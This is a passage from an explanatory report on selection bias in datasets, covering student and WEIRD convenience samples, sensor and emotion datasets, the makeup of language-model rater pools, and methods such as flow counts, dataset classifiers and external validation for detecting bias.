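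### Benchmarks made only of hard cases

A test set can also be too difficult to represent everyday use. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) tested general-purpose AI models on 50 demanding X-rays and scans. Common datasets consist mostly of ordinary diseases with clear signs, so they chose cases that distinguish experts from beginners and described their benchmark as "deliberately spectrum-biased". Qualified radiologists scored 83 percent and trainees 45 percent. The best of five models tested in August 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5, scored 30 percent, though much newer models have since replaced it.

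None of these scores estimates how accurate people or models would be in a normal working day. Suppose 5 percent of a hospital's scans are as hard as those in the benchmark, and a model gets 30 percent of these and 95 percent of the others right. Its overall accuracy is about 92 percent. That figure would better predict how many errors the hospital should expect, while the score on hard cases would show which scans the model is more likely to get wrong.

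Choosing hard cases also means deciding which kinds of difficulty to include. Datta and colleagues accepted only cases with a single clear diagnosis that a reader could reach from the image alone. Radiologists also see cases that have many possible diagnoses or need other test results, so a model that does well on the benchmark could still be overconfident when an image does not contain enough information for a diagnosis.

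## Convenience samples: what models learn from students, volunteers and crowdworkers

Hospitals can study the patients who arrive, but researchers who need healthy people have to recruit them, and most take whoever is easiest to reach. These convenience samples include students on a course, colleagues who answer a poster, and people paid to do short online tasks. Psychologists have argued since the 1940s about whether such samples lead to wrong conclusions. This matters for machine learning because many models that recognise emotion, stress or movement learned from convenience samples, and small groups of paid raters have shaped how language models behave.

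### How people end up in a study

Many universities require introductory psychology students to take part in research. *How Random is That?*, an article from the Association for Psychological Science (APS), reports that in 1999 students made up 86 percent of the samples in one leading social psychology journal and 63 percent in another. The psychologist Peter Killeen told APS that students are "cheaper than white rats". The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett estimated that without students she could run only a quarter of her experiments.

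Researchers who recruit from a psychology course get people of about 20 who did well at school. In the United States, 75 to 80 percent of psychology majors are women. Engineers who put up a poster in their own department may get a sample that is just as young and educated but mostly male. Even two groups of students can differ greatly. Basil, in *Student Samples in Research*, notes that a survey on sexual attitudes at a small religious college would reveal little about older, married students at a commuter college.

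Online panels reach people outside universities. When APS interviewed psychologists in the early 2000s, one estimated that web participants were five to ten years older than students and often two-thirds male. Feldman Barrett pointed out that these participants also had above-average incomes, since they could afford a computer and an internet connection. Access has widened since then, but a panel still contains only people who signed up to do studies.

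The study itself also affects who takes part. Someone who has trouble concentrating may avoid an experiment with a thousand nearly identical trials, or join and then fail the attention checks. People who volunteer for long-running health studies, such as UK Biobank, tend to be healthier than those who decline. Laboratories often exclude people with heart disease or a psychiatric diagnosis to protect them from harm, which further narrows the range of health in the sample.

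### Why critics distrust student samples

The best-known criticism of student samples is a 1986 article by the psychologist David Sears about social psychology's reliance on "college sophomores". Sears argued that, compared with older adults, students have a less settled sense of self, better cognitive skills and a stronger tendency to comply with authority. Basil considers how each trait would affect a study. If students' opinions are less settled, an experiment on persuasion may correctly identify how people change their minds but overestimate how easily they do so. If students reason better than most people, a study of decisions may overestimate how systematically the public thinks.

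Druckman and Kam (2009) point out in *Students as Experimental Participants* that Sears argued from what was known about students and presented no evidence that studies of students had reached wrong conclusions.

The criticism later widened from the use of students to the countries participants came from. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2009), in *The Weirdest People in the World*, described the usual participants as WEIRD: Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. They cite Jeffrey Arnett's analysis of six leading psychology journals from 2003 to 2007, which found that 96 percent of participants came from Western industrialised countries, home to 12 percent of the world's population. An American was about 300 times as likely to take part in one of these studies as someone from outside the West. In the leading journal of social psychology, 67 percent of the American samples consisted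 entirely of psychology undergraduates.

A narrow sample can still give the right answer if people everywhere are alike in the relevant way, or if the people in the sample are close to the human average. Henrich and colleagues reviewed studies that compared societies and concluded that WEIRD people are often at one end of the range. Their most famous example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line looks longer or shorter depending on which way the arrowheads at its ends point. In a 1966 study of 16 societies, American undergraduates saw two lines as equal only when one was about a fifth longer than the other, while San foragers in southern Africa showed no measurable illusion. The researchers proposed that people who grow up among buildings with square corners learn to see certain angles as signs of depth.

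Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, argue that this explanation is almost certainly false. The illusion also occurs in animals, in touch, with figures that contain no straight lines, and in people who were born blind and later gained sight. The explanation also conflicts with historical data. In 1905, the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers found that the illusion was strongest among the Urális and Sholagas, two forest peoples of southern India, and weaker among English participants.

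Amir and Firestone dispute only the claim that culture creates such illusions, so the count of who takes part in research still stands. The question about vision also remains open, because newer experiments found marked differences between people in Namibian villages and city dwellers in Britain and the United States on several other illusions. The dispute shows that a narrow sample is not enough to establish an error, and that researchers have to measure the same thing in other people.

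### How much students differ from other people

Robert Peterson, a business professor at the University of Texas, collected such measurements in *On the Use of College Students in Social Science Research* (2001). He used 30 meta-analyses, which are studies that pool the results of earlier ones. Together, they gave separate results for students and other adults on 65 relationships, such as the link between an attitude and a behaviour.

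According to APS, nearly one in five of the relationships ran in opposite directions in the two groups. Another 29 percent ran in the same direction but were at least twice as strong in one group as in the other. Nearly half of the relationships therefore differed substantially.

Some of these differences may be less important than they sound. A correlation of 0.04 among students and 0.10 among other adults counts as a twofold difference, though both are weak. Two correlations close to zero can easily have opposite signs by chance. The students and the other adults were also mostly in different studies, which may have used different methods. Peterson concluded only that researchers should at least repeat a study with students from another university before generalising from it.

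Hanel and Vione (2016), in *Do Student Samples Provide an Accurate Estimate of the General Public?*, avoided the problem of differing methods by using a single survey. The World Values Survey asked the same questions of 6,352 students and 78,385 non-students, whom Hanel and Vione call the general public, in 59 countries. The students were 22 years old on average, and the general public 43. Hanel and Vione compared the two groups on five personality traits and seven attitudes, such as trust in strangers and tolerance of dishonesty.

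Cohen's d expresses each gap between students and the public as the difference between their averages divided by the standard deviation. Averaged over all countries, the gaps were small. The largest was in conscientiousness, where students scored 0.25 standard deviations lower. Within single countries, most gaps fell between −0.5 and 0.5, and some reached 0.8. At a gap of 0.5, the average student scores higher than about 69 percent of the public.

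The direction of the gaps also varied from country to country. Students were less conscientious than the public in Brazil, China and Germany, but more conscientious in Colombia and Pakistan. Hanel and Vione tried to predict the gaps from how much each country's culture values independence, and succeeded for only one of the 12 variables. Researchers therefore can't correct student scores by adding a fixed amount, because the correction that works in Germany would increase the error in Colombia.

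With about 106 students per country, chance alone would produce many gaps of 0.1 and a few of 0.2, but it can't explain the large ones. Of 537 comparisons between students and the public, 322 gave evidence that the two groups were alike, 175 gave evidence that they differed, and 40 were inconclusive. The personality results are the least reliable, since the survey measured each trait with only two questions.

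Peterson found students slightly more alike than other adults, while Hanel and Vione found that students varied as much as the public. The results may differ partly because many of the earlier studies compared students with another narrow group, such as housewives. Another reason may be that Hanel and Vione used the World Values Survey, which included students from across a whole country. A hundred volunteers from one psychology course could well be more alike than the students in that survey.

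### The defence of student samples

Druckman and Kam defend using student samples in experiments, where researchers randomly assign people to receive a treatment or not and compare the two groups. If the treatment has the same effect on everyone, any sample will give the right estimate on average. The estimate can be wrong when the effect depends on some trait and the sample's mix of that trait differs from the population's.

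A simulated experiment on persuasion illustrates this. A message shifts people's opinions by 5 points if they have no settled view, not at all if their view is completely settled, and by an amount in between for everyone else. Each sample has 200 people, half of whom receive the message.

| Sample | How settled people's views are | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 90% not settled, 10% completely settled | 4.5 points |
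| General population | Halfway on average | 2.5 points |
| Party convention delegates | 10% not settled, 90% completely settled | 0.5 points |

An analyst who reports only the average effect among students will overstate the population effect by 2 points. But if the analyst measures how settled each person's views are and estimates how the effect changes as views become more settled, all three samples give the right answer on average. The effect is 5 points for people with no settled view and falls to zero as views firm up. The analyst can then calculate the average effect for any population whose mix of views is known.

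This works as long as the sample varies at least a little on the trait. The simulated student sample has only 20 people with settled views, so the margin of error for the effect on them is three times as wide as for the other 180. It also has nobody in between, so it could not show whether the effect falls steadily, as it does in the simulation, or stays high until views are almost completely settled.

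Druckman and Kam conclude that critics should have to name the trait that makes students unsuitable. Sometimes the suspected trait does not differ between students and other adults. In 2005, Kam asked students the political knowledge questions from a national survey of American adults. On a scale from 0 to 1, the students averaged 0.34 and the adults 0.27. On a measure of how much people enjoy thinking, the students averaged 0.64 and the adults 0.60.

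In other cases a relevant trait does differ, as in an experiment that APS describes. The psychologist Tom Pyszczynski asked judges in Arizona to set bail for a woman accused of prostitution. Judges who had first been reminded of death set an average of $450, compared with $50 for the others. Students' opinions of prostitution varied more than the judges' did, and the reminder's effect on students depended on whether they disapproved of it. In Germany, where prostitution is legal, a similar experiment found little effect. Attempts to replicate this line of research have had mixed results, but the example shows how an effect can depend on an attitude that varies between groups and countries.

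Larger comparisons mostly support the defence. In *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples*, Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018) used online convenience samples to repeat 27 survey experiments that other researchers had run on nationally representative samples. Drawing on 101,745 responses, they report that the two sets of results matched very closely, which they attribute to the treatments having much the same effect on everyone. *In Defense of External Validity*, a dissertation that repeated five classic social psychology experiments, found a few small differences between the average answers of students and other adults, but never found that the effect under study depended on which group took part.

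The evidence has two limits. Detecting a difference between two effects takes far more people than detecting either effect, so a small study that finds no difference is weak evidence that the effects are the same. The agreement may also depend on the kind of experiment. The political scientists Yanna Krupnikov and Adam Levine compared workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, with a panel from the polling company YouGov. The correlation between the effects in the two samples was only 0.41, and agreement was weaker for treatments that Krupnikov and Levine expected to affect some groups more than others.

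A study's setting can matter more than who its participants are. Druckman and Kam cite experiments on political television in which the programmes had much less influence once people could choose whether to watch them. Even a perfectly representative sample would not have revealed this if the researchers had made everyone watch.

### Why prediction asks more of a sample

An experiment can give the right result with an unusual sample because it compares two groups that are unusual in the same way. Suppose students remember 12 words from a list unaided and 15 with a memory technique, while people in their seventies remember 8 and 11. An experiment on students will show that the technique adds 3 words, which is also right for older people. But a model trained on the students to predict scores will predict that a 75-year-old who uses the technique will remember 15 words, which is 4 too many,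 because its predictions reflect the students' better memory.

For a predictive model to work in the target population, the whole relation between inputs and outcome must be the same there as in the sample. The sample must also cover the range of inputs found in that population, so a sample of people who are all about 20 is inadequate for a population of all ages.

Some relations carry over from a narrow sample to other groups. A 2002 study that Basil co-authored and later described compared how three samples reacted to the death of Diana, Princess of Wales: students, visitors to a website and people reached through random telephone numbers. The samples differed in age, sex and how strongly they identified with Diana. In all three, people who identified with her more strongly were more eager to watch the funeral, and the strength of this relation was statistically the same. A model that used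 identification as its input could have learned this relation from the students alone, but a forecast of the television audience based on the students' average interest could have been badly wrong.

Other relations change from sample to sample. Basil cites a 2014 analysis by Peterson and Dwight Merunka, in which about four dozen samples from business ethics research differed in their averages and in how strongly one answer predicted another. In another study, students playing games with money differed from a representative sample in how selfishly they behaved and in how men's choices compared with women's. A model trained on those students would have learned the wrong relation between sex and generosity.

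Models that detect stress from physical signals face the same problem. Basil notes that younger people generally have stronger physical reactions to fright. An experiment on students would correctly find that a frightening film raises the heart rate, and this would probably hold for older people too. But a detector also depends on the size of the rise. Suppose fright raises young people's heart rates by 20 beats a minute on average and older people's by 10, with a standard deviation of 6 in each group. A detector trained to raise an alarm at a rise of 10 beats would detect fright in 95 percent of the young people but only half of the older ones.

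### The people in emotion and sensor datasets

Many public datasets for recognising emotion, stress or activity come from a few dozen people in one laboratory. The table describes five widely used ones.

| Dataset | What it records | People | Age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEAP | EEG (brain activity) and other body signals during music videos | 32 | 19 to 37 years old; half women |
| SEED | EEG during Chinese film clips | 15 | Average age 23; 8 women |
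| WESAD | Heart, skin and movement signals during a stress test | 15 | Average age 27.5; 3 women |
| CASE | Heart and other body signals during emotional videos | 30 | 22 to 37 years old; half women |
| UCI HAR | Smartphone movement during six everyday activities | 30 | 19 to 48 years old |

These datasets contain 122 people in total, none older than 48. WESAD's invitation also excluded pregnant women, heavy smokers, and people with mental disorders, chronic illness or heart disease. Excluding them from a stress test is reasonable, but a doctor might well want to monitor stress in some of them.

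Emotion datasets made from faces and voices have similar gaps. *Representational bias in expression and annotation of emotions in audiovisual databases* (Saakyan, Hakobyan and Drimalla, 2021) examined 130 of these datasets, published between 1996 and 2020. Most had about as many women as men. Only 49 gave participants' ages as numbers, and in those the youngest participant was on average 20 and the oldest 45. Few included children or people over 65. Even these ranges can overstate the coverage, because one older participant widens the range of a dataset made up almost entirely of students.

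Only 53 datasets included any information on participants' race or ethnicity. White people appeared in 33 of them and made up an average of 81 percent of participants in those datasets. Asian people appeared in 31 and averaged 63 percent. Black and Hispanic people appeared in only eight and were always a minority, averaging 9 and 7 percent respectively. Developers can't tell whether the datasets without this information are more or less representative.

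Equal numbers of men and women don't guarantee equal accuracy either. Saakyan and colleagues point out that many systems find the face with a separate detector before judging its expression, and this detector may work less well for one sex.

### What happens when the people or the setting change

A sensor dataset can look much larger than it is. Henry, Lloyd and colleagues (2023), in *On the robustness of machine learning models for stress and anxiety recognition*, tested stress detectors on WESAD and CASE. Every 6 seconds, they calculated features such as average heart rate from the previous 30 seconds of data. An hour of recording gives about 600 rows per person, or about 9,000 for 15 people. Neighbouring rows share 24 of their 30 seconds, so they are nearly identical.

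If a developer splits the rows randomly into training and test sets, nearly every test row will have a near-copy from the same person in the training set, so the model can score well partly by recognising people. Leaving one person out of training at a time and testing on that person avoids this. Henry and colleagues found that not all earlier studies had done this.

Testing a detector on each person after training it on the others estimates how well it works on another person of the same kind. With 15 people, this estimate is rough. If the detector works on 12 of them, its success rate is 80 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 52 to 96 percent. The estimate doesn't measure how well the detector works on people aged 70.

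Henry and colleagues went further by training on one experiment and testing on the other, which they believed nobody had done for stress detection. CASE's participants wore a pulse sensor on a finger and watched videos. WESAD's wore one on the wrist, had more freedom to move, and went through a standard stress test. Models transferred consistently only when the training signal was clean. When trained on the noisy wrist signal, they often learned patterns in the noise, such as traces a moving hand might leave. Deep learning did not transfer meaningfully better than simpler methods.

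The study also recommends training on a wide range of emotional states, because a detector can misclassify states that are missing from its training data. For example, one trained only on calm and stress may label excitement as stress. The comparison changed the setting, the sensor and the way of provoking emotion, but both groups were healthy young adults, so a detector that passed this test could still fail on older people or patients.

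In 2012, Mark Albert and colleagues ran a test that varied the people studied. They used data from 18 healthy people and 8 patients with Parkinson's disease to train models to recognise from a phone's movements whether its owner was walking, standing or sitting.

| People in the training data | People in the test data | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy people | Other healthy people | 86.0% |
| Patients with Parkinson's | Other patients | 75.1% |
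| Healthy people | Patients with Parkinson's | 60.3% |

The model trained on healthy people did 26 points worse on patients than on healthy people. Training on other patients recovered about 15 points, and the other 11 reflect how much harder the patients' movements were to classify. This split is approximate because there were only eight patients. It may also understate the harm from unsuitable training data, because the model trained on patients was trained on fewer people.

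In *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in Affect Detectors with Constructed Categories of Student Identity*, Nasiar, Belitz and colleagues (2025) built models that infer pupils' emotions from how they use a mathematics program. Observers in American classrooms recorded whether each pupil seemed bored, confused, frustrated or absorbed, and the models learned to predict these records. The pupils also described themselves in their own words, and the researchers grouped the pupils by what they mentioned.

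The model for confusion had an AUROC of 0.72 for pupils who called themselves boys and 0.62 for those who called themselves girls. It was 0.55, close to guessing, for pupils who mentioned one particular West African nationality and 0.66 for those who mentioned another origin. But the model for frustration did slightly better on the West African pupils than on the others, and the model for boredom did worse on boys than on girls.

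These groups were very small, with 13 boys, 21 girls and 18 West African pupils, so Nasiar and colleagues treat the gaps as reasons to collect more data. Because the pupils all came from one small city and the models had trained on pupils like them, the gaps can't show how well a model would work elsewhere. A 2014 study cited in the paper, by Jaclyn Ocumpaugh and colleagues, examined this and found that emotion detectors failed to carry over between pupils from urban, suburban and rural areas.

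### Who decides what the right answer is

The people who label a dataset also affect what a model learns. In emotion datasets, they judge which emotion each face shows, and the model learns to reproduce their judgements. Saakyan and colleagues found that only 9 of the 130 emotion datasets gave the labellers' ages and only 13 gave their race or ethnicity. There is evidence that people read emotions more accurately in faces from their own ethnic group, and that older people are less sensitive to negative emotions. If the labellers are mostly young and white, a model could therefore learn their interpretations even when the dataset includes faces from every continent.

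Developers of language models use paid raters in a similar way. A rater compares two answers to the same request and chooses the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to give each answer a score r so that

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If 70 percent of raters prefer A, its score will be about 0.85 higher than B's. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores.

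The mix of raters can determine which answer a model learns to give. Suppose members of one group prefer answer A to answer B 80 percent of the time, and members of another prefer it 30 percent of the time. If the first group supplies four fifths of the raters, A wins 70 percent of comparisons. But if the first group makes up only a fifth of the model's users, A would win only 40 percent of comparisons among all users, so the model learns to give A even though most users like it less.

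An early and unusually well-documented pool of raters helped train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2022 that they had hired about 40 contractors, partly for how well their judgements agreed with the researchers' own. The pool was therefore selected on the same judgements it was hired to supply. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey, 22 percent were Filipino, 22 percent Bangladeshi and 17 percent American. Most had a degree, about three quarters were under 35, and none was over 65. The respondents were less Western than the participants in a typical psychology experiment, but just as young.

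### Whose opinions models express

In 2023, Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic gave a language model questions from international surveys and compared its answers with those of people in different countries. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. Asking it to answer as someone from another country moved its answers closer to that country's, but they sometimes relied on stereotypes. Translating the questions into another language did not reliably bring the answers closer to those of that language's speakers.

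In the same year, Mohammad Atari and colleagues, including Henrich, compared ChatGPT's answers with those of people in 65 countries. The more a country's culture differed from that of the United States, the less ChatGPT's answers resembled those of people there (r = −0.70).

Raters are only one possible cause, since these models learned mostly from English text. Shibani Santurkar and colleagues examined the raters' influence more directly by comparing models before and after training on human feedback. Feedback moved the models' opinions towards those of liberal, well-educated and wealthier Americans. People over 65 were among the groups whose views the models reflected least well, which fits the absence of older people from the InstructGPT survey. This doesn't prove that the raters were responsible, because older people may also write less of the text on the web. All of these tests used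 models from 2023 or earlier, so the gaps may be larger or smaller in current ones.

### What changes when the pool is wider

Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released the PRISM dataset in 2024 to find out how much the choice of raters matters. It contains 8,011 conversations between 21 language models and 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Each person chose what to talk about, rated the answers and filled in a survey about themselves, so researchers can link a rating to the person who gave it. The participants included British and American samples chosen to match each country's census on traits such as age and sex.

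Kirk and colleagues found that people from different backgrounds raised different topics and that the ranking of the models depended on whose ratings were counted, so a developer who had asked only one group could have picked a different model as the best. PRISM is still a convenience sample in some respects, because its participants came from an online panel and almost all of the conversations were in English. People who speak no English are therefore missing, whatever country they live in.

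A larger project in 2025 suggests that wider recruitment is not enough. Lily Hong Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people, in representative samples from five countries, about which answers they preferred. The respondents' preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading language models. If both answers in a comparison express the same values, a rater who holds different values cannot show it and will look like everyone else in the data.

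Zhang and colleagues therefore prompted a model to write sets of deliberately varied answers. Training methods then learned the differences between people's preferences much better. The team used this approach to build Community Alignment, a dataset of almost 200,000 comparisons in several languages. The dataset widened the range of both answers and raters, and the results indicate that a preference dataset needs variety in both.

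### A model trained on psychology experiments

The debate about student samples applies directly to Centaur, a machine learning model that Marcel Binz and colleagues presented in 2025. They further trained Llama 3.1, an open language model from Meta, on the results of 160 psychology experiments, which contain more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. Given a description of an experiment and a person's choices so far, Centaur predicts what that person will do next.

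Binz and colleagues held back some participants from training and found that Centaur predicted their choices better than psychologists' existing models in almost every experiment. It also predicted choices well in experiments whose story or structure had changed. These are demanding tests of whether the model can handle a new task, but most of the participants came from the same kinds of samples as those in the training data. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that the data lean strongly towards WEIRD populations.

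The defence of student samples only partly supports Centaur. It applies to estimates of a treatment's effect, but Centaur predicts the choice itself, so any difference in people's baseline behaviour adds directly to its prediction error.

Undergraduates can behave very differently from other populations in the ultimatum game, a bargaining experiment. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. According to Henrich and colleagues, players in industrialised societies, mostly undergraduates, typically offer between 40 and 50 percent and often reject offers below about 30 percent. When Henrich ran the game with the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon, they offered 26 percent on average and almost never refused a low offer. A model trained only on undergraduates would predict that the Machiguenga would offer nearly twice as much as they did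 and reject offers that they accepted.

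## How to find selection bias in a dataset

Selection bias is hard to find because the cases that would reveal it are missing from the data. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have a disease. It could be a random 10 percent sample of a population of 10,000 people, 2,000 of them ill. It could also come from a population of 9,000 people, 1,000 of them ill, if 20 percent of the sick and 10 percent of the healthy entered the dataset. The records can be identical in both cases, so no calculation on them can determine whether the true rate is 20 percent or 11 percent. Every check for selection bias needs outside information or an assumption about how cases entered the data.

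### Counting the cases lost at each step

The easiest check is a flow count, which requires only the developer's own notes. It lists how many cases the developer started with, how many each step removed and why. It is more useful if it also gives the outcomes of the removed cases. For example, a hospital that wants to predict which pneumonia patients will die might start with 10,000 admissions, then record how many each step removed, why, and how many of those patients died.

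| Reason for removal | Patients removed | Deaths among them | Patients remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed less than 24 hours | 1,500 | 300 (20%) | 8,500 |
| No blood test | 500 | 20 (4%) | 8,000 |
| Moved to another hospital, outcome unknown | 1,000 | Unknown | 7,000 |

Of the 7,000 patients who remain, 8.0 percent (560) died, compared with 9.8 percent of all 9,000 patients with a known outcome. The rule about short stays caused this drop, since the rule about blood tests removed people who were less likely to die, which would raise the rate. The count also shows that 1,000 patients moved to other hospitals, so the developer's next step is to ask those hospitals what happened to them.

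A flow count omits cases lost before its first row, such as patients who died at home. An auditor can learn about these earlier losses by interviewing the people who collected the data. *Bias by Design?* (Arias-Duart, Cardello and Cortés, 2025) reports such interviews for a Spanish research project on diseases of old age. Most participants lived in cities, because the hospitals were there, and one study recruited from a private hospital, whose patients tend to be wealthier. The healthy comparison groups were younger than the patients because healthy old people were hard to find, so a model could learn to detect age instead of disease.

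The interviewers also looked at the limited background data they had. In a study of hearing loss, the standard list of occupations had no category for homemakers. After someone added one, 35 percent of the women and none of the men fell into it. This kind of audit finds plausible problems with little effort, but it doesn't measure how much they would harm a model.

### Comparing the data with a census or registry

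If reliable figures exist for the target population, a developer can compare them with the dataset. Suppose 12 percent of a dataset's 2,000 lung cancer patients are over 75, compared with 30 percent in a national cancer registry. A random sample of that size would usually come within 2 points of the registry's figure, so chance can't explain the gap.

The outside figures must describe the population the model will be used on. A census suits an app for all adults, but a model for a memory clinic needs figures on people who go to memory clinics, and these may not exist. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* notes that finding bias in a whole test set requires a good estimate of the target population's features. Without one, developers can still compare parts of the dataset with each other. For example, the type of scanner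 used on a slide should not depend on the patient's age. If it does, old and young patients probably came from different places.

Comparing a dataset with the population one variable at a time can miss gaps in combinations of variables. Suppose half of a population is female and half is over 60. If all the women in a dataset are under 60 and an equal number of men are all over 60, both percentages match the population, but the dataset has no older women. Arias-Duart and colleagues found a mild version of this in an Alzheimer's study. Women were on average two years younger than men among both the healthy participants and the Alzheimer's patients, and four years younger among people with mild cognitive impairment.

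A dataset can also match the population on every variable it records and still be biased. The Household Pulse survey adjusted for education and race but overestimated vaccination by more than ten percentage points. A match on age and sex is weak evidence that a dataset is representative if people's health, politics or trust in doctors affected whether they entered it.

Many datasets don't record enough for even a basic comparison. According to the Radiological Society of North America, only 17 percent of 23 public chest X-ray datasets reported race or ethnicity. *Geographic and demographic gaps in publicly available Alzheimer’s disease datasets* found that 9 of 24 datasets had no information on sex and 12 had none on ethnicity.

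### Training a classifier to tell datasets apart

A developer who has a second collection of cases, even one without recorded outcomes, can train a classifier to guess which collection each case came from. If both are random samples of the same population, the classifier can do no better than chance on new cases.

In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011), Torralba and Efros trained classifiers to identify which of 12 object recognition datasets an image came from, a task they called Name That Dataset. They used 1,000 training images from each dataset, and most of the datasets were meant to be as varied as possible. The best classifier was right for 39 percent of new images, compared with 8 percent for guessing, and it was still improving as they added data. When they used only cars cropped from the images in five datasets, the classifier was right 61 percent of the time, compared with 20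 percent for guessing. Caltech-101 had mostly side views of cars, and ImageNet had many racing cars.

Torralba and Efros also tested whether such differences affect a model's performance. They trained models on each of six collections to recognise pictures containing a car, then tested every model on all six. They scored the models by average precision, which is 100 percent when a model ranks every picture with a car above every picture without one. The score averaged 53.4 percent when the training and test images came from the same collection and 27.5 percent when they came from different ones.

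A few models scored higher on other collections than on the one they were trained on. One that learned to recognise people from ImageNet scored 20.7 percent on ImageNet and averaged 33.9 percent on the other collections, mainly because two of those were easy. A fairer comparison tests different models on the same collection. On ImageNet's pictures of people, models trained on other collections averaged only 13.1 percent. For both cars and people, the model trained on a collection's own images beat the average of the models trained elsewhere on all six test sets.

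Part of the problem was that each collection had only a narrow selection of pictures without the object. A model learns what a car is partly from pictures without cars. When Torralba and Efros added such pictures from all six collections to the tests, performance fell by about 20 percent on three popular collections.

Image collections have since become thousands of times larger, but they are no harder to tell apart. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) trained a neural network on a million images from each of three modern collections, one from Flickr and two from the wider web. The network correctly identified the source of 84.7 percent of new images, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing. A network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4 percent. With six collections, the larger network's accuracy was 69.2 percent.

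As a control, Liu and He split a single collection at random into pretend datasets. A network could tell these apart only by memorising individual training images, which became impossible as they added more images. The networks had therefore found real differences between the original collections. Of the 20 possible sets of three collections, the hardest to tell apart included both of those drawn from Common Crawl, which suggests that much of the difference between collections comes from the source of their images.

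If a classifier can tell which of two datasets a record came from, the datasets differ, but the difference may be harmless. For example, if one hospital prints its name in the corner of every X-ray, a classifier can identify that hospital's images perfectly. A model trained to detect fractures may not use the name, provided that fractures are equally common at both hospitals. But if one hospital sends only its worst cases, the model may learn to predict fractures from the name.

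A dataset can be biased even if the classifier fails to distinguish it from the target population. Suppose a dataset leaves out a group that makes up 2 percent of the population but is otherwise representative. Given equal numbers of cases from the dataset and the population, the best possible classifier would be right 51 percent of the time, barely better than guessing, yet a model trained on the dataset could be wrong about everyone in the missing group. The test also compares only inputs. In the earlier example of 200 defendants with identical records, it would find no difference between those the judge released and all 200, although the released defendants reoffended at a third of the average rate.

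### Testing the model on outside cases

External validation means testing a finished model on data from a different place, time or group than the data it was built on. It is more expensive than the previous checks because it requires outcomes as well as inputs, but it measures the model's errors, which are what a developer cares about.

A random split of the original data can't replace it, for the same reason that holding back some of the *Digest*'s returned cards would not have exposed its error. The model's error rate in the target population is

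P(s = 1) × (error among selected cases) + P(s = 0) × (error among unselected cases)

where s is again 1 for cases that enter the dataset. Every case in a random test set has s = 1, so the test estimates only the error among selected cases. Suppose the dataset represents 60 percent of the population, and the model is wrong about 10 percent of selected cases and 30 percent of the others. Its true error rate is 18 percent. A test set from the same data will give about 10 percent.

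Testing a model on data from outside its original sample can reveal large drops in performance. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) describes a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that found 87 percent of cases in its validation study. In public health clinics in northern India, it found between 60 and 80 percent, and its specificity was as low as 14 percent in some settings, meaning that it wrongly flagged 86 of every 100 people without the disease.

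The Indian clinics differed in their cameras as well as their patients. Their cameras photograph the eye without drops to widen the pupil, which gives poorer images. To find the cause of a fall in performance, a developer has to vary one thing at a time, for instance by testing the same patients with both cameras. *Systematic auditing is essential to debiasing machine learning in biology* gives a procedure for doing this with models that predict which proteins interact. An auditor first compares a model's score on a held-out part of the original dataset with its score on an independent dataset. If the scores differ, the auditor forms a hypothesis about the bias, changes the training data or the model to test it, and checks whether the score changes as expected.

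A model can also pass an outside test that has the same gap as its training data. If two hospitals both leave out patients without a blood test, a model built at one may do well on the other's data but fail on untested patients at both. An outside test is most informative when its cases were selected differently from the training data. For example, a sample of everyone who arrived in a given month would include untested patients and expose the failure.

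The outside sample must also be large enough for each group of interest. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, calculated the sample size needed to test software that looks for tuberculosis in chest X-rays. A study needs about 139 infected patients of each sex to estimate a sensitivity of about 90 percent to within 5 percentage points. If a tenth of patients are infected, the study must include about 1,400 men and 1,400 women. Of the 21 datasets they checked, 14 may have been too small.

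A system's overall sensitivity, the share of all cases it finds, can be very different from its sensitivity for one group. If a system finds 84 percent of all cases and women make up 47 percent of the cases, it might find as few as 66 percent of the women's cases, because all of the missed cases could be women's. If a group makes up 14 percent of the cases, the same system might find none of that group's cases.

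### Automated audits

Software can search a dataset for warning signs before anyone trains a model on it. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents G-AUDIT, a tool developed at Johns Hopkins University with the US Food and Drug Administration. It looks for shortcuts, which are features that predict the outcome in the dataset for reasons unrelated to the disease. *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (ICT&Health, 2026) gives an example with skin photographs from two clinics. One clinic treated people at high risk of cancer and often put a ruler in the picture to track a growth. The other was a general practice with a different camera. A model trained on both sets of photographs could learn to associate rulers with cancer, and would then have little basis for judging a photograph taken with a phone.

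G-AUDIT gives each recorded attribute, such as age or clinic, two scores. The first is utility, which measures how much the attribute A reveals about the outcome Y. It is based on mutual information:

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

The entropy H(Y) measures how uncertain the outcome is, and H(Y | A) measures how uncertain it remains once A is known. Suppose two clinics supply equal numbers of patients, and 50 percent of the first clinic's patients have cancer, compared with 10 percent of the second's. The overall rate is 30 percent, which gives an entropy of 0.881 bits. Knowing the clinic reduces this to 0.734 bits. The difference, 0.147 bits, is the mutual information, which would be zero if both clinics had the same cancer rate. The tool adjusts the result for chance and for the number of categories.

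The second score is detectability. G-AUDIT trains a model to guess the attribute from the image, text or table, and calculates the mutual information between the guesses and the true values. It makes each guess with a model that was not trained on that case. An attribute is risky when both scores are high, because the shortcut then works and a model can find it.

Drenkow and colleagues tried the tool on 25,331 images from ISIC 2019, a public collection for telling malignant skin growths from benign ones.

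| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
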